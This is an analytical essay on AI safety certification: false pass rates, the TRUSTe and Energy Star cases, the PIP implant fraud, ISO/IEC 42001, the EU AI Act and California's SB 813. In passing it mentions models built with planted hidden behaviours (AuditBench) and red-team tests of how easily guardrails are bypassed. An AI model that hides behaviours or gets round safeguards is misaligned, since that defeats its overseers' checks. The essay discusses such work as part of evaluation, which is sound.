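Raising the share of safe systems that pass to 100% adds little to the certificate's value. Cutting the share of unsafe systems that pass from 20% to 5% adds much more, since it reduces the unsafe share of certified systems from one in 20 to one in 77. A strict certifier that refuses half of all safe systems inconveniences developers, but its certificate still gives buyers some evidence that a system is safe.

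How far a certificate should raise confidence also depends on what share of the systems on offer are safe. If that share were 20%, the first certifier's certificate would raise the hospital's confidence to only 54%. A buyer who hears that a certifier is "95% accurate" can't work out how far to trust a certified system without a rough idea of this share. She also needs to know that the pass rates are based on actual harm, since any certifier could get a perfect score by defining "safe" as "certified by us".

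### Finding out the pass rates

An outsider can estimate the false pass rate most directly by submitting things that should fail and counting how many pass. Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, did this with Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products. They set up four fake companies and submitted 20 products that didn't exist (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010). Energy Star certified 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It rejected two and hadn't answered on the other three when the investigation ended, so it passed 88% of the products it decided on.

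That figure shows how rarely Energy Star caught an applicant who lied, because GAO gave its products excellent energy figures on paper. It isn't a false pass rate for ordinary products, since most manufacturers may not lie. GAO also didn't test the checks that officials said they relied on after products went on sale. Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products, but its controls were effective for two of those four, where it insisted on a particular firm it had chosen. Energy Star later revamped its certification process, as Wendt reported in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*.

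AI researchers can plant faults in a similar way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and measured how well an automated investigator could find them.

Most buyers can't run such tests, so they have to judge certifiers by other signs. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a similar problem: how a novice can choose between two disagreeing experts without being able to follow their technical reasons. He finds each expert's track record the most promising evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, a novice can tell that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy.

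Goldman also noted that a novice who can't check most of the experts' premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. But he warned that a practised debater can look better informed than he is. Someone judging a certificate can similarly check whether the certifier has replied in public to its technical critics, and whether the replies address their objections.

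Credentials such as accreditation are another sign, but they are only as good as the accreditor's knowledge of how often the certifier's verdicts prove correct. A novice can also look at the experts' interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have sponsored research on more promising drugs, which could explain some of the gap, but it would be unwise to assume that this explains all of it. Certifiers paid by the companies they certify warrant the same suspicion of bias.

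These signs help a buyer rank certifiers, which is what Goldman wanted them for, but they don't let her estimate a certifier's false pass rate. She may have good reason to think one certifier is more careful than another and still have no idea whether the more careful one's rate is 5% or 50%.

### When two certifiers agree

How much a second certificate should raise confidence depends on whether the two certifiers' mistakes are related. If both certifiers have the pass rates of the first example and their mistakes are unrelated, the second certificate raises confidence that the system is safe from 95% (odds of 19 to 1) to 98.9% (about 90 to 1). If the second certifier copies the first, confidence stays at 95%.

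Goldman proved, more generally, that a second expert's opinion adds nothing if he is just as likely to follow the first expert when the first is wrong as when the first is right. This holds even if he follows the first expert only 40% of the time. For his opinion to add anything, he must have some chance of catching the first expert's errors, either by investigating independently or by critically examining the first expert's reasons.

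The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, a buyer who sees two AI certificates should ask whether the certifiers used the same tests or relied on the same data from the developer, because a flaw in shared tests or data could have misled both.

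Disagreement between certifiers can be more revealing than agreement. If two certifiers apply the same requirements to the same system and reach opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) calls for periodic reviews of how consistent certifiers are with one another. Such reviews could expose a careless certifier among careful ones, but would miss any error that all the certifiers shared.

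### Why clean records say little about rare disasters

Astronomers can earn a good track record because everyone can check their predictions on a known date. Certifiers can't earn one this way for the harms that people most want an AI certificate to rule out, because there is no known date when everyone will find out whether the certifiers were right.

Suppose an unsafe model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster and a safe model has practically none. A hopeless certifier that has passed ten unsafe models still has a 90% chance of getting through the year without a disaster. A perfect certifier is almost sure to do so, so one clean year does little to tell them apart. After almost seven years, the hopeless certifier would still have an even chance of a clean record, and by then the developers would have replaced all ten models several times.

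Clean records are equally weak evidence for a claim about the risk itself. Showing with 95% confidence that a type of model has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year would take about 3,000 model-years without a disaster (for example, 3,000 models for one year or 300 for ten). Thirty clean model-years rule out only risks above roughly 10% a year. Both calculations assume that the models are alike and that conditions don't change. But developers alter their models and criminals learn better ways of misusing them, so past records are weaker evidence than these calculations imply.

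The record of a certifier's errors is also one-sided. Outsiders may eventually hear that some certified models were unsafe, but they almost never hear that a refused model was safe, because nobody finds out if the developer shelves it.

Cihon and colleagues class safety against rare threats as a "credence attribute", a quality that outsiders can identify only through repeated observation or at great cost. They think an organised certifier can do this better than a single user because it can collect observations from many settings. That seems right for common faults, such as bias against some group of patients. Collecting observations helps much less with disasters, because there may be none to observe. A certifier could build a record faster by counting more frequent failures, such as cases where outsiders bypassed guardrails within a month of certification, but someone would then have to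 show that those failures predict disasters.

### What certificates do in a market

Economists have a well-known reason for wanting certificates anyway. In 1970 George Akerlof described how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers about the product. Suppose half the AI products on sale are good and worth $100 to a buyer, and half are worthless. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50. If a good product costs $60 to make, its maker loses money on every sale and stops selling it. Only worthless products remain, and once buyers realise this they pay nothing. A reliable certificate would prevent this, because buyers would pay up to $100 for a certified product.

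Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply Akerlof's argument to AI. They argue that a company that pays for safety teams and outside testing can't charge more for its product if its rivals make the same claims without doing the work. In a 2026 survey they cite of 56 people in venture capital, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Asking companies to disclose more only partly solves the problem, because a company that documents its model's weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, while a company that keeps quiet does not.

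Some evidence from other industries suggests that certificates can be informative. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which firms certified to ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, were more likely to practise such management, and firms that practised it performed better environmentally. Well-run firms may be keener to apply, which would help explain the pattern even if certification changed no firm's behaviour. The certificate would still help a buyer find a cleaner supplier.

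But certifiers may profit from telling buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that under certain conditions a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. It can still take a large share of the money to be made.

In a simple case, products vary evenly in value from $0 to $100, and without a certifier buyers pay $50 for any of them. A certifier then sells certificates for just under $50 each without testing anything. If buyers believe that only a worthless product would go without a certificate, a seller who doesn't buy one can't charge anything. So virtually every seller buys one, which makes the buyers' belief correct. Buyers still pay about $50, but nearly all of it now goes to the certifier. They learn nothing about the certified products, because good and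 bad products get the certificate at practically the same rate, giving a likelihood ratio of about 1. Sellers buy the certificate because buyers draw conclusions from its absence, an effect that Stahl and Strausz (2017) also describe for certificates that sellers seek.

In Lizzeri's model, sellers know how good their products are. AI developers often don't, and much of the point of testing a model is to discover abilities they were unaware of. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) gives sellers only partial knowledge. In its model, a monopoly certifier would reveal everything sellers already knew by offering certificates at different prices, so that sellers sorted themselves by which one they chose. But it would restrict new testing, and might do none at all, even if testing cost it nothing.

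Sellers with better products gain more from tests. If the certifier offers a more informative test to sellers with poor prospects, sellers with good prospects are tempted to choose it too, and the certifier has to let them keep more of their profit to stop them. To limit how much profit it gives up, the certifier tests less. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should concentrate on encouraging certifiers to gather new information.

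Other models give somewhat different predictions. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, though in practice it may also let developers shop around for a lenient certifier. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. In their model, a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard but tests less often. Pass/fail labels are common in practice, and according to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that issue them, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential.

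None of these models was built for AI, and their assumptions may make the market look better than it is. They assume that buyers reason correctly about what a certificate means and are the ones harmed if a product is bad. But when criminals use someone else's AI system to attack a hospital, the harm falls on the hospital, which had no say in whether the system's buyer paid for a reliable certificate.

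### The websites that bought trust seals

Edelman compared a certifier's verdicts with how the certified companies behaved, which buyers of certified products can rarely do. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a private organisation that certified their privacy practices. Edelman took about half a million of the most visited sites and looked up their scores from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to check for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He also looked at BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter checks.

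| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. In Edelman's data, TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, which gives the seal a likelihood ratio of 0.45. The odds that a site was trustworthy were 39 to 1 before a visitor checked for the seal and about 17 to 1 after she saw it. A certificate with the same ratio would lower the hospital's confidence in an AI system from 80% to 64%.

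One possible explanation is that certified sites were more complicated and so had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman checked this by comparing only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and the TRUSTe sites still did worse. The good result for BBBOnLine is less certain. Its ratio was 2.4, but the advantage would have nearly disappeared if four more of its sites had failed, and it is not statistically significant by the usual standard in Edelman's regressions.

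Edelman attributes this to self-selection. A seal is especially valuable to a site that visitors have reason to distrust, and TRUSTe's seal was easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and several of its rules repeated what the law or the credit card companies already required. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change anything.

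By SiteAdvisor's later measurements, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. (The 5.4% in the table covers only members among the most visited sites.) Edelman suggests that early, reputable members gave the seal a good reputation, and less reputable sites could then benefit from it because users were slow to notice the change.

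TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before it passed. Whether the 12% helps its case depends on which applicants failed. The assumption most favorable to TRUSTe is that all of them were untrustworthy. The 924 certified sites in Edelman's sample would then have come from about 1,050 applicants, and TRUSTe would have caught 126 of the 176 untrustworthy ones, for a false pass rate of 28%. But 17% of the applicants would have been untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all the sites, so even a fairly good check would have left the certified sites more likely to be untrustworthy than the rest.

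TRUSTe could also have objected that Edelman measured the wrong thing. It certified privacy practices, and its rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what the site's software could do. A site could therefore deserve its seal and still send its customers a lot of junk email. Edelman knew this, but he thought that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and that SiteAdvisor measured what they cared about.

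### The 2026 case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification of AI systems in several tiers. The lowest would rely largely on evidence that responsible developers already produce, such as test results and incident records, which independent bodies would verify. Higher tiers would require evidence that a system benefits people once it is in use. They compared ten existing instruments, from the European Union's AI Act to developers' own toolkits, and found that none required evidence of benefit and only one, the Swiss-developed Digital Trust Label, gave the market a strong signal.

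Cihon and colleagues call a signal strong if buyers can recognise and use it, which doesn't mean it is accurate. TRUSTe's seal was easy to recognise, and Microsoft and eBay displayed it prominently. The lowest tier of certification is also weak because it relies on developers' evidence, and Cihon and colleagues point out that applicants can mislead an assessor who works only from the applicants' documents. They recommend that assessors gather their own evidence and keep reassessing what they have certified.

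Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that buyers may not care about certificates, and they want certificates to count in procurement rules and in the decisions of investors and insurers. Their example is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customers' data, which became practically compulsory once large businesses started demanding it from suppliers. If that happened with AI certificates, self-selection would matter less, because nearly all developers, good or bad, would apply. The certificate's value would then depend almost entirely on the certifiers' pass rates. The proposal includes independent oversight of certifiers, and an overseer could estimate their false pass rates by sending them systems with planted faults, as GAO did when it submitted its alarm clock to Energy Star.

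## Stating the claim and choosing the criteria

TRUSTe and Edelman could argue about whether a website deserved its seal because visitors couldn't tell from the seal what TRUSTe had checked. The claim "This AI is safe" can lead to the same dispute. A developer may mean that its model seldom insults customers, while a hospital takes the claim to mean that the model won't give a patient the wrong dose. No event could settle which of them was right, because nobody has said what would count as a failure.

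### Making the claim specific enough to be false

Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that DoseCheck, a fictional AI product that reads prescriptions and suggests corrections, is safe. To make this a claim the hospital could disprove, the vendor has to answer six questions.

| Question | The vendor's answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which object? | Version 3.2 of the product, with the drug database supplied | Later versions, the language model inside it, the company |
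| Which harms? | A wrong dose that reaches a patient because of a suggestion | Stolen patient records, delays in treatment |
| Whose use? | Qualified pharmacists who follow the instructions | Other staff, and anyone who wants to do harm |
| Which setting? | Adult hospital wards where a pharmacist approves every change | Children's wards, automatic approval |
| What period? | The calendar year 2027 | Everything after it |
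| What level of risk? | At most one such error per 100,000 prescriptions | Errors that DoseCheck fails to catch |

The full claim would then be: "During 2027, suggestions from DoseCheck version 3.2 will cause a wrong dose to reach a patient at most once per 100,000 prescriptions. This applies when qualified pharmacists follow the instructions, use the supplied drug database, check prescriptions on adult hospital wards, and approve every change themselves."

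A hospital could test this claim. If it checks 2,000 prescriptions a day, it would need about 150 days (300,000 prescriptions) without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the limit. This assumes that somebody notices every error, so the hospital would also need a reliable way to find them.

A risk of one in 100,000 is easy to underestimate. At that rate, this hospital could expect about seven wrong doses a year, and 500 hospitals of the same size could expect more than 3,600. An average can also hide a group that bears most of the risk. If patients with kidney disease account for 2% of prescriptions and suffer all the errors, their risk is one in 2,000, even though the vendor has kept its promise. A careful claim therefore includes a separate limit for any group likely to fare worse. The hospital would also want to know whether DoseCheck prevents more errors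 than it causes, which this claim doesn't address.

A claim about an AI system needs to specify its object with particular care, because developers can build many products from one model. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, was a version of Mythos 5 with extra guardrails. A certifier could truthfully say both that Fable with its guardrails resists most attempts at misuse and that the model underneath is very dangerous. If a developer lets anyone download a model, the public learns little from a claim about the product with its guardrails, because a criminal can remove the guardrails.

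A claim about intended users also has little bearing on criminals, who don't follow instructions. The European Union's AI Act deals with this by making developers of high-risk systems consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended purpose.

California law shows how much depends on how the covered harms are defined. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, summarises the state's current definition of a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. Because a $900 million theft falls below that threshold, a certificate that covers only catastrophic risk could be correct about a model that helps criminals commit such a theft every year.

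### What different criteria can establish

The DoseCheck claim sets a limit on the risk itself. The buyer learns what she most wants to know from a pass, and the certifier can be wrong, because the harm either stays below the limit or exceeds it. Aviation regulators also set limits of this kind. Under American guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't fly a new aircraft for a billion hours before it is approved, so they calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which they have measured over decades. Nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, so a certifier that quotes a similar figure for an AI catastrophe is mostly reporting somebody's judgement.

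Limits on capability are easier to check. If a certifier refuses any model that completes more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks, a pass shows that the testers couldn't get the model to do better with the time and tools they had. If the model really lacks the ability, it can't cause harm that depends on that ability, whoever uses it and whatever happens to its guardrails. If the certifier is wrong, an outsider could prove it with one demonstration in which the same model completes 35 of the tasks with better tools. But developers keep making models more capable, and once a model exceeds the limit, its developer has to hold it back or argue that something else makes it safe.

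That argument usually relies on safeguards. Requiring a product to have a filter against hacking requests reveals very little, because a bad filter meets the requirement, and the certifier could be wrong only by failing to notice that there was no filter. Fable already had guardrails when the government blocked it, so it would have passed. A better criterion is that a skilled team must fail to get past the filter in 40 hours. A pass then shows how much effort the filter withstood, and another team of similar skill could prove the certifier wrong by getting through in ten hours.

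A certifier can also require management processes, for example that a named executive reviews a risk assessment before each release. When a company passes, the certifier is claiming that these reviews take place. That claim may be false, perhaps because the company forged the minutes, but a disaster wouldn't disprove it, because the executive may have read an accurate assessment and released a dangerous model anyway.

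Process requirements have a sensible defence. They cover models that don't exist yet, and a company that never looks for faults is unlikely to find them. Certified firms tended to perform better in the studies of environmental management that Cihon and colleagues cite. To find out whether the same is true of AI companies, somebody would have to compare the harm done by certified and uncertified companies' models.

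Other criteria measure a developer against its peers, usually by requiring it to follow best practice. A pass shows that it takes the precautions its better competitors take. The certifier can be wrong about what those competitors do, and even if it is right, a careless developer passes when the whole industry is careless. American courts faced this problem after two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a gale in 1928. Most tugs didn't carry radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a precaution that is plainly worth taking. Comparison is most useful when nobody can say what the right limit would be, and it has the advantage that the requirement rises as the industry improves.

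One certificate can use more than one of these criteria. DoseCheck's vendor could accept a limit on the risk of dosing errors, because hospitals can count them. For the theft of patient records, it could accept a test of safeguards, because thefts may be too rare to count. The certificate should then list the criterion for each harm, since a reader who sees only the word "safe" will probably assume that the strongest criterion applies to everything.

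### Standards for how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known AI standard with its own certificates. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers and sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then assesses its risks against those criteria and chooses controls to reduce the risks. An annex lists 38 possible controls, and the organisation may leave some out if it gives a reason.

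Once a company has written down its risk limit, the limit is an independent criterion, because an auditor who finds that the company exceeded it can refuse the certificate. But the company could set a very generous limit, keep excellent records and pass. A buyer who sees such a certificate should ask for its scope, the risk criteria and the list of controls the company left out.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman. The main question in the June 2026 dispute over Fable was how easily people could bypass one product's guardrails, which a certificate of this kind doesn't address.

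ISO/IEC 42006 followed in 2025. It adds requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. This should make it less likely that an unqualified auditor passes a badly run company, but even the best auditor can't use the standard to determine how dangerous the company's models may be.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and breaks each into outcomes that an organisation should achieve. One outcome is to show that a system is safe and that its remaining risk doesn't exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. The framework doesn't prescribe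 what that tolerance should be. A company that calls itself "aligned with NIST" therefore tells a buyer very little unless it also discloses what risk tolerance it set and when.

### The breast implants with a certified quality system

Patients have been badly hurt after a certifier approved a manufacturer's management. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier with official authority to assess medical devices, approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark, Europe's sign of conformity, on its implants. For years PIP filled many of them with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone. It described the approved gel in its paperwork, and its staff hid the evidence when TÜV's auditors were due.

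French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. Common estimates are that at least 300,000 women had received PIP implants by then. In 2012, a British expert group found that the implants were roughly two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

The EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and had never ordered a test of the implants or looked at PIP's business records. A patient who sued TÜV argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the court held that European law at the time gave certifiers no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it too. French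 appeal courts reached opposite conclusions in 2015 and 2021 about whether TÜV had been negligent.

The women needed to know what was inside their own implants. TÜV's approval mainly covered how PIP organised its design and production, but the CE mark on the product didn't make that clear. TÜV could have followed its procedures exactly and still told patients nothing about the gel in a given implant.

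PIP's managers were determined to cheat, and they might also have sent doctored samples to a laboratory. But an inspector who took implants from a hospital's shelves would have had a chance of catching them, whatever the paperwork contained. The EU has since changed its medical device rules to require certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

Developers change their products so often that an AI company could, without intending fraud, release a model that differs from the one in its records. An auditor can guard against this by testing the service that customers actually use.

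### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the same legal mechanisms as EU product laws, including the CE mark and officially designated certifiers called notified bodies. Before a company sells a high-risk AI system, it must show that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. For most uses on the act's high-risk list, including screening job applicants and marking exams, the company makes this assessment itself, without a notified body. Some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, need an outside assessment unless the company has followed approved standards. AI built into products that already need a safety check, such as lifts, goes through the procedure for those products.

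The act requires a company to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, so the company can't change the pass mark after seeing the result, but it does choose the pass mark. The company must also keep the remaining risk at a level "judged to be acceptable", and in a self-assessment it makes that judgment itself, at least until a public authority investigates.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill this gap. European standards bodies write them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the parts of the act the standard covers.

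The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the high-risk duties and gave the lack of standards as a main reason. None had yet appeared in the *Official Journal*, and the first draft released for public comment, on quality management, had come out only the month before. The start date for the listed uses has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

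The standards bodies wrote that draft even though ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. The Commission's research service had explained in 2024 that the act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights, while the international standards start from an organisation's own objectives. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore no substitute for conformity with the act. A vendor that claims to meet "the European AI standard" should be able to name the standard and say where the *Official Journal* lists it.

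### Who chooses the metrics in California

California has come closest to deciding in law who should write the criteria for AI safety, but it has changed its approach several times. Its 2025 transparency law left large developers to describe their own risk thresholds in published frameworks (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two departments to recommend certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. The vendors would provide the attestations themselves (Ropes & Gray, *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework*, 2026).

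Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, concerns outside assessors. The table compares two of its drafts with the law Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 and with the proposals his administration published two months later.

| Version | Who chooses the metrics | What follows from a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft | Private bodies, in plans that the Attorney General would approve | A certified model, and a presumption in court that its developer took reasonable care |
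| Draft of June 2026 | A public commission | A finding that the system meets the law's minimum, or substantially exceeds it |
| Law of September 2026 | Private verifiers, in their applications to a state agency | Evidence that a court may weigh |
| Proposals of November 2026 | The state sets standards and licensed verifiers turn them into tests | The legislature would have to decide |

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's successive versions, shows that the early draft would have let a private body designated by the Attorney General certify AI models. That body would have withdrawn certificates from models that failed "the requirements prescribed by" the body itself. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. A certificate based on the body's own requirements would therefore have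 made it harder for victims to sue.

By June the bill had become almost the opposite. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member commission that included two people from AI businesses, an academic, a representative of workers and the Attorney General. The commission would have written a minimum standard to assess whether a system met the requirements of state law, and an advanced standard to assess whether it substantially exceeded them and followed emerging best practice. The advanced standard had to cover foreseeable misuse and whether the system's level of risk was appropriate given its purpose, the people it affected, and how likely and severe the harms were.

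The word "appropriate" leaves the hardest judgement open, but the commission would have had to make it in public. Each published standard would have stated the type of system it covered and its adoption date, so anyone could have checked whether the criteria came before the verdict. The standards were voluntary, so developers could still have ignored the scheme.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill unless it was amended, argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over several years for such work. The chamber also complained that the bill didn't make clear whether the standards would be only advisory or would in effect be regulations. The committee took the criticism seriously and suggested more staff, or working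 groups that would draft standards for the commission to consider.

The chamber had taken a different position the year before, when it signed a letter objecting that AI auditing lacked the clear, comprehensive standards companies and courts needed before they could rely on an auditor's report. The chamber could consistently want standards and doubt that a particular commission could write them. But the final bill dropped the commission without assigning the writing of standards to any other public body.

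GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", or verifiers, which choose the metrics for their own assessments. An applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it "proposes using", and the law defines a verifier partly by its expertise in identifying those metrics.

The agency has some influence over the choice. It must consider existing standards, convene working groups and publish criteria for who may become a verifier, and it could presumably turn down an applicant with poor metrics. Another clause mentions audits performed under a standard "identified under this chapter", which suggests the agency may end up with a list of approved standards. But the law doesn't require it to write a common test or set a pass mark. A verifier that changes what it put in its application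 must report the change in its next annual report, but the law doesn't require prior approval.

A verifier that commits to a test before seeing a model, and keeps to it, has an independent criterion. But another verifier may have committed to an easier test. Both would have the same official title, and a developer could read their methods and hire whichever suited its model. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the companion law that sets up a registry of AI auditors, said that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 gives the job of assessing models to outside verifiers, but it also lets each verifier propose its own test.

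There is a case for not fixing the metrics in law yet, since nobody knows which ones predict harm and a legislature that fixed them in 2026 might have chosen the wrong ones. The committee's analysis quotes Anthropic, which argued in 2024 that it wasn't obvious what standards AI systems should meet, and that the way to learn was to try out a testing regime and gather evidence. Thermometry improved in much the same way, as people used rival instruments for generations.

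But Regnault learned which thermometers to prefer by comparing their readings, and SB 813 doesn't require verifiers to assess the same models or publish their results in a comparable form. They only have to provide summaries of their methods, and they may redact parts to protect trade secrets or security. The agency could still arrange comparisons itself. Without comparisons, the state may learn very little from ten verifiers with ten different tests about which test works.

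The object of the assessment changed as well. In the June draft, an audit assessed an AI system or model. By the July hearing, McNerney had agreed to recast the minimum standard in terms of internal controls. The enacted law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. Verifiers are supposed to be experts in the risks a model poses, but the audit defined in the law is closer to TÜV's work at PIP. A reader who learns that a model has "passed a California audit" could easily mistake a finding about the company's controls for one about the model.

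The law also requires the agency to state prominently that publishing criteria doesn't amount to endorsing any AI system. Audits are voluntary, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive, so a court can ask what the auditor examined and how well. This rule is far more cautious than the presumption in the early draft.

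Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because California would be creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them. The alliance's worry about conflicting rules has some merit, but a buyer in California can't wait for every standard to be finished, and SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable.

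### The November proposals

Within weeks of signing SB 813, Newsom ordered the state to bring forward some of the two laws' deadlines by about a year and convened four outside experts to advise on stronger laws. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. Its central recommendation is that "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under its proposals, independent testing would be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment.

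UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed verifiers would have to turn the standards into testing procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts, had argued for years for a similar arrangement, in which governments set the outcomes they want and licensed private bodies compete to find ways of achieving them.

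This would answer the complaint that private firms decide how much risk the public bears, but it would still leave much to the verifiers. Suppose the state's standard were that a model must not give serious help to someone attacking a hospital's computers. One verifier might fail any model that breaks into even one simulated hospital network. Another might check only whether the model refuses plainly worded requests for help. Both would say they had applied the state's standard, but the choice between their tests would decide which models pass.

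Someone therefore needs the authority to tell a verifier that it has translated the standard badly. The report's proposals would give the state at least part of that authority. According to CalMatters, the state would license verifiers, could revoke the licences of those that lacked expertise or independence, and would consider assigning verifiers to developers. Assigning them would also stop developers from choosing the verifier with the easiest test. Regulators who received unredacted findings could compare how different verifiers had interpreted the same sentence, which the public can't do under SB 813.

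The report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health, although its coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors would make those easier to assess later. If the proposals became law, the certificate itself would need to state this limit, because a school buying a certified model for its pupils might otherwise assume that someone had checked whether the model was good for them.

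None of this was law at the start of December 2026. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena) reports that Newsom, who was about to leave office, announced on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and that he wanted it passed within 30 days. By 1 December he was describing bills drafted by four lawmakers, whom he didn't name, and an executive order planned for the following week that would let agencies start preparing before the bills passed. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that McNerney had proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations. A new legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, was more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call a special session, which would allow the laws to take effect immediately.

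Becerra has called the report "a starting point" and promised to put robust standards and independent verification into law. Until he and the legislature do so, SB 813 lets the verifiers choose the metrics, so anyone shown a favourable assessment under it should ask the verifier which metrics it used and when it chose them.

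## When AI companies write the criteria themselves

Under California's new law, outside verifiers will propose their own metrics for assessing AI developers. The largest developers already write metrics for themselves, run the tests, judge the results and decide whether to release the model. Anthropic published its first framework for this process in September 2023, and OpenAI published one that December.

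Both frameworks set out much the same process for deciding on a release. The company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company adds safeguards, and someone senior signs off on the judgement that they are good enough.

### How OpenAI cleared Astra for release

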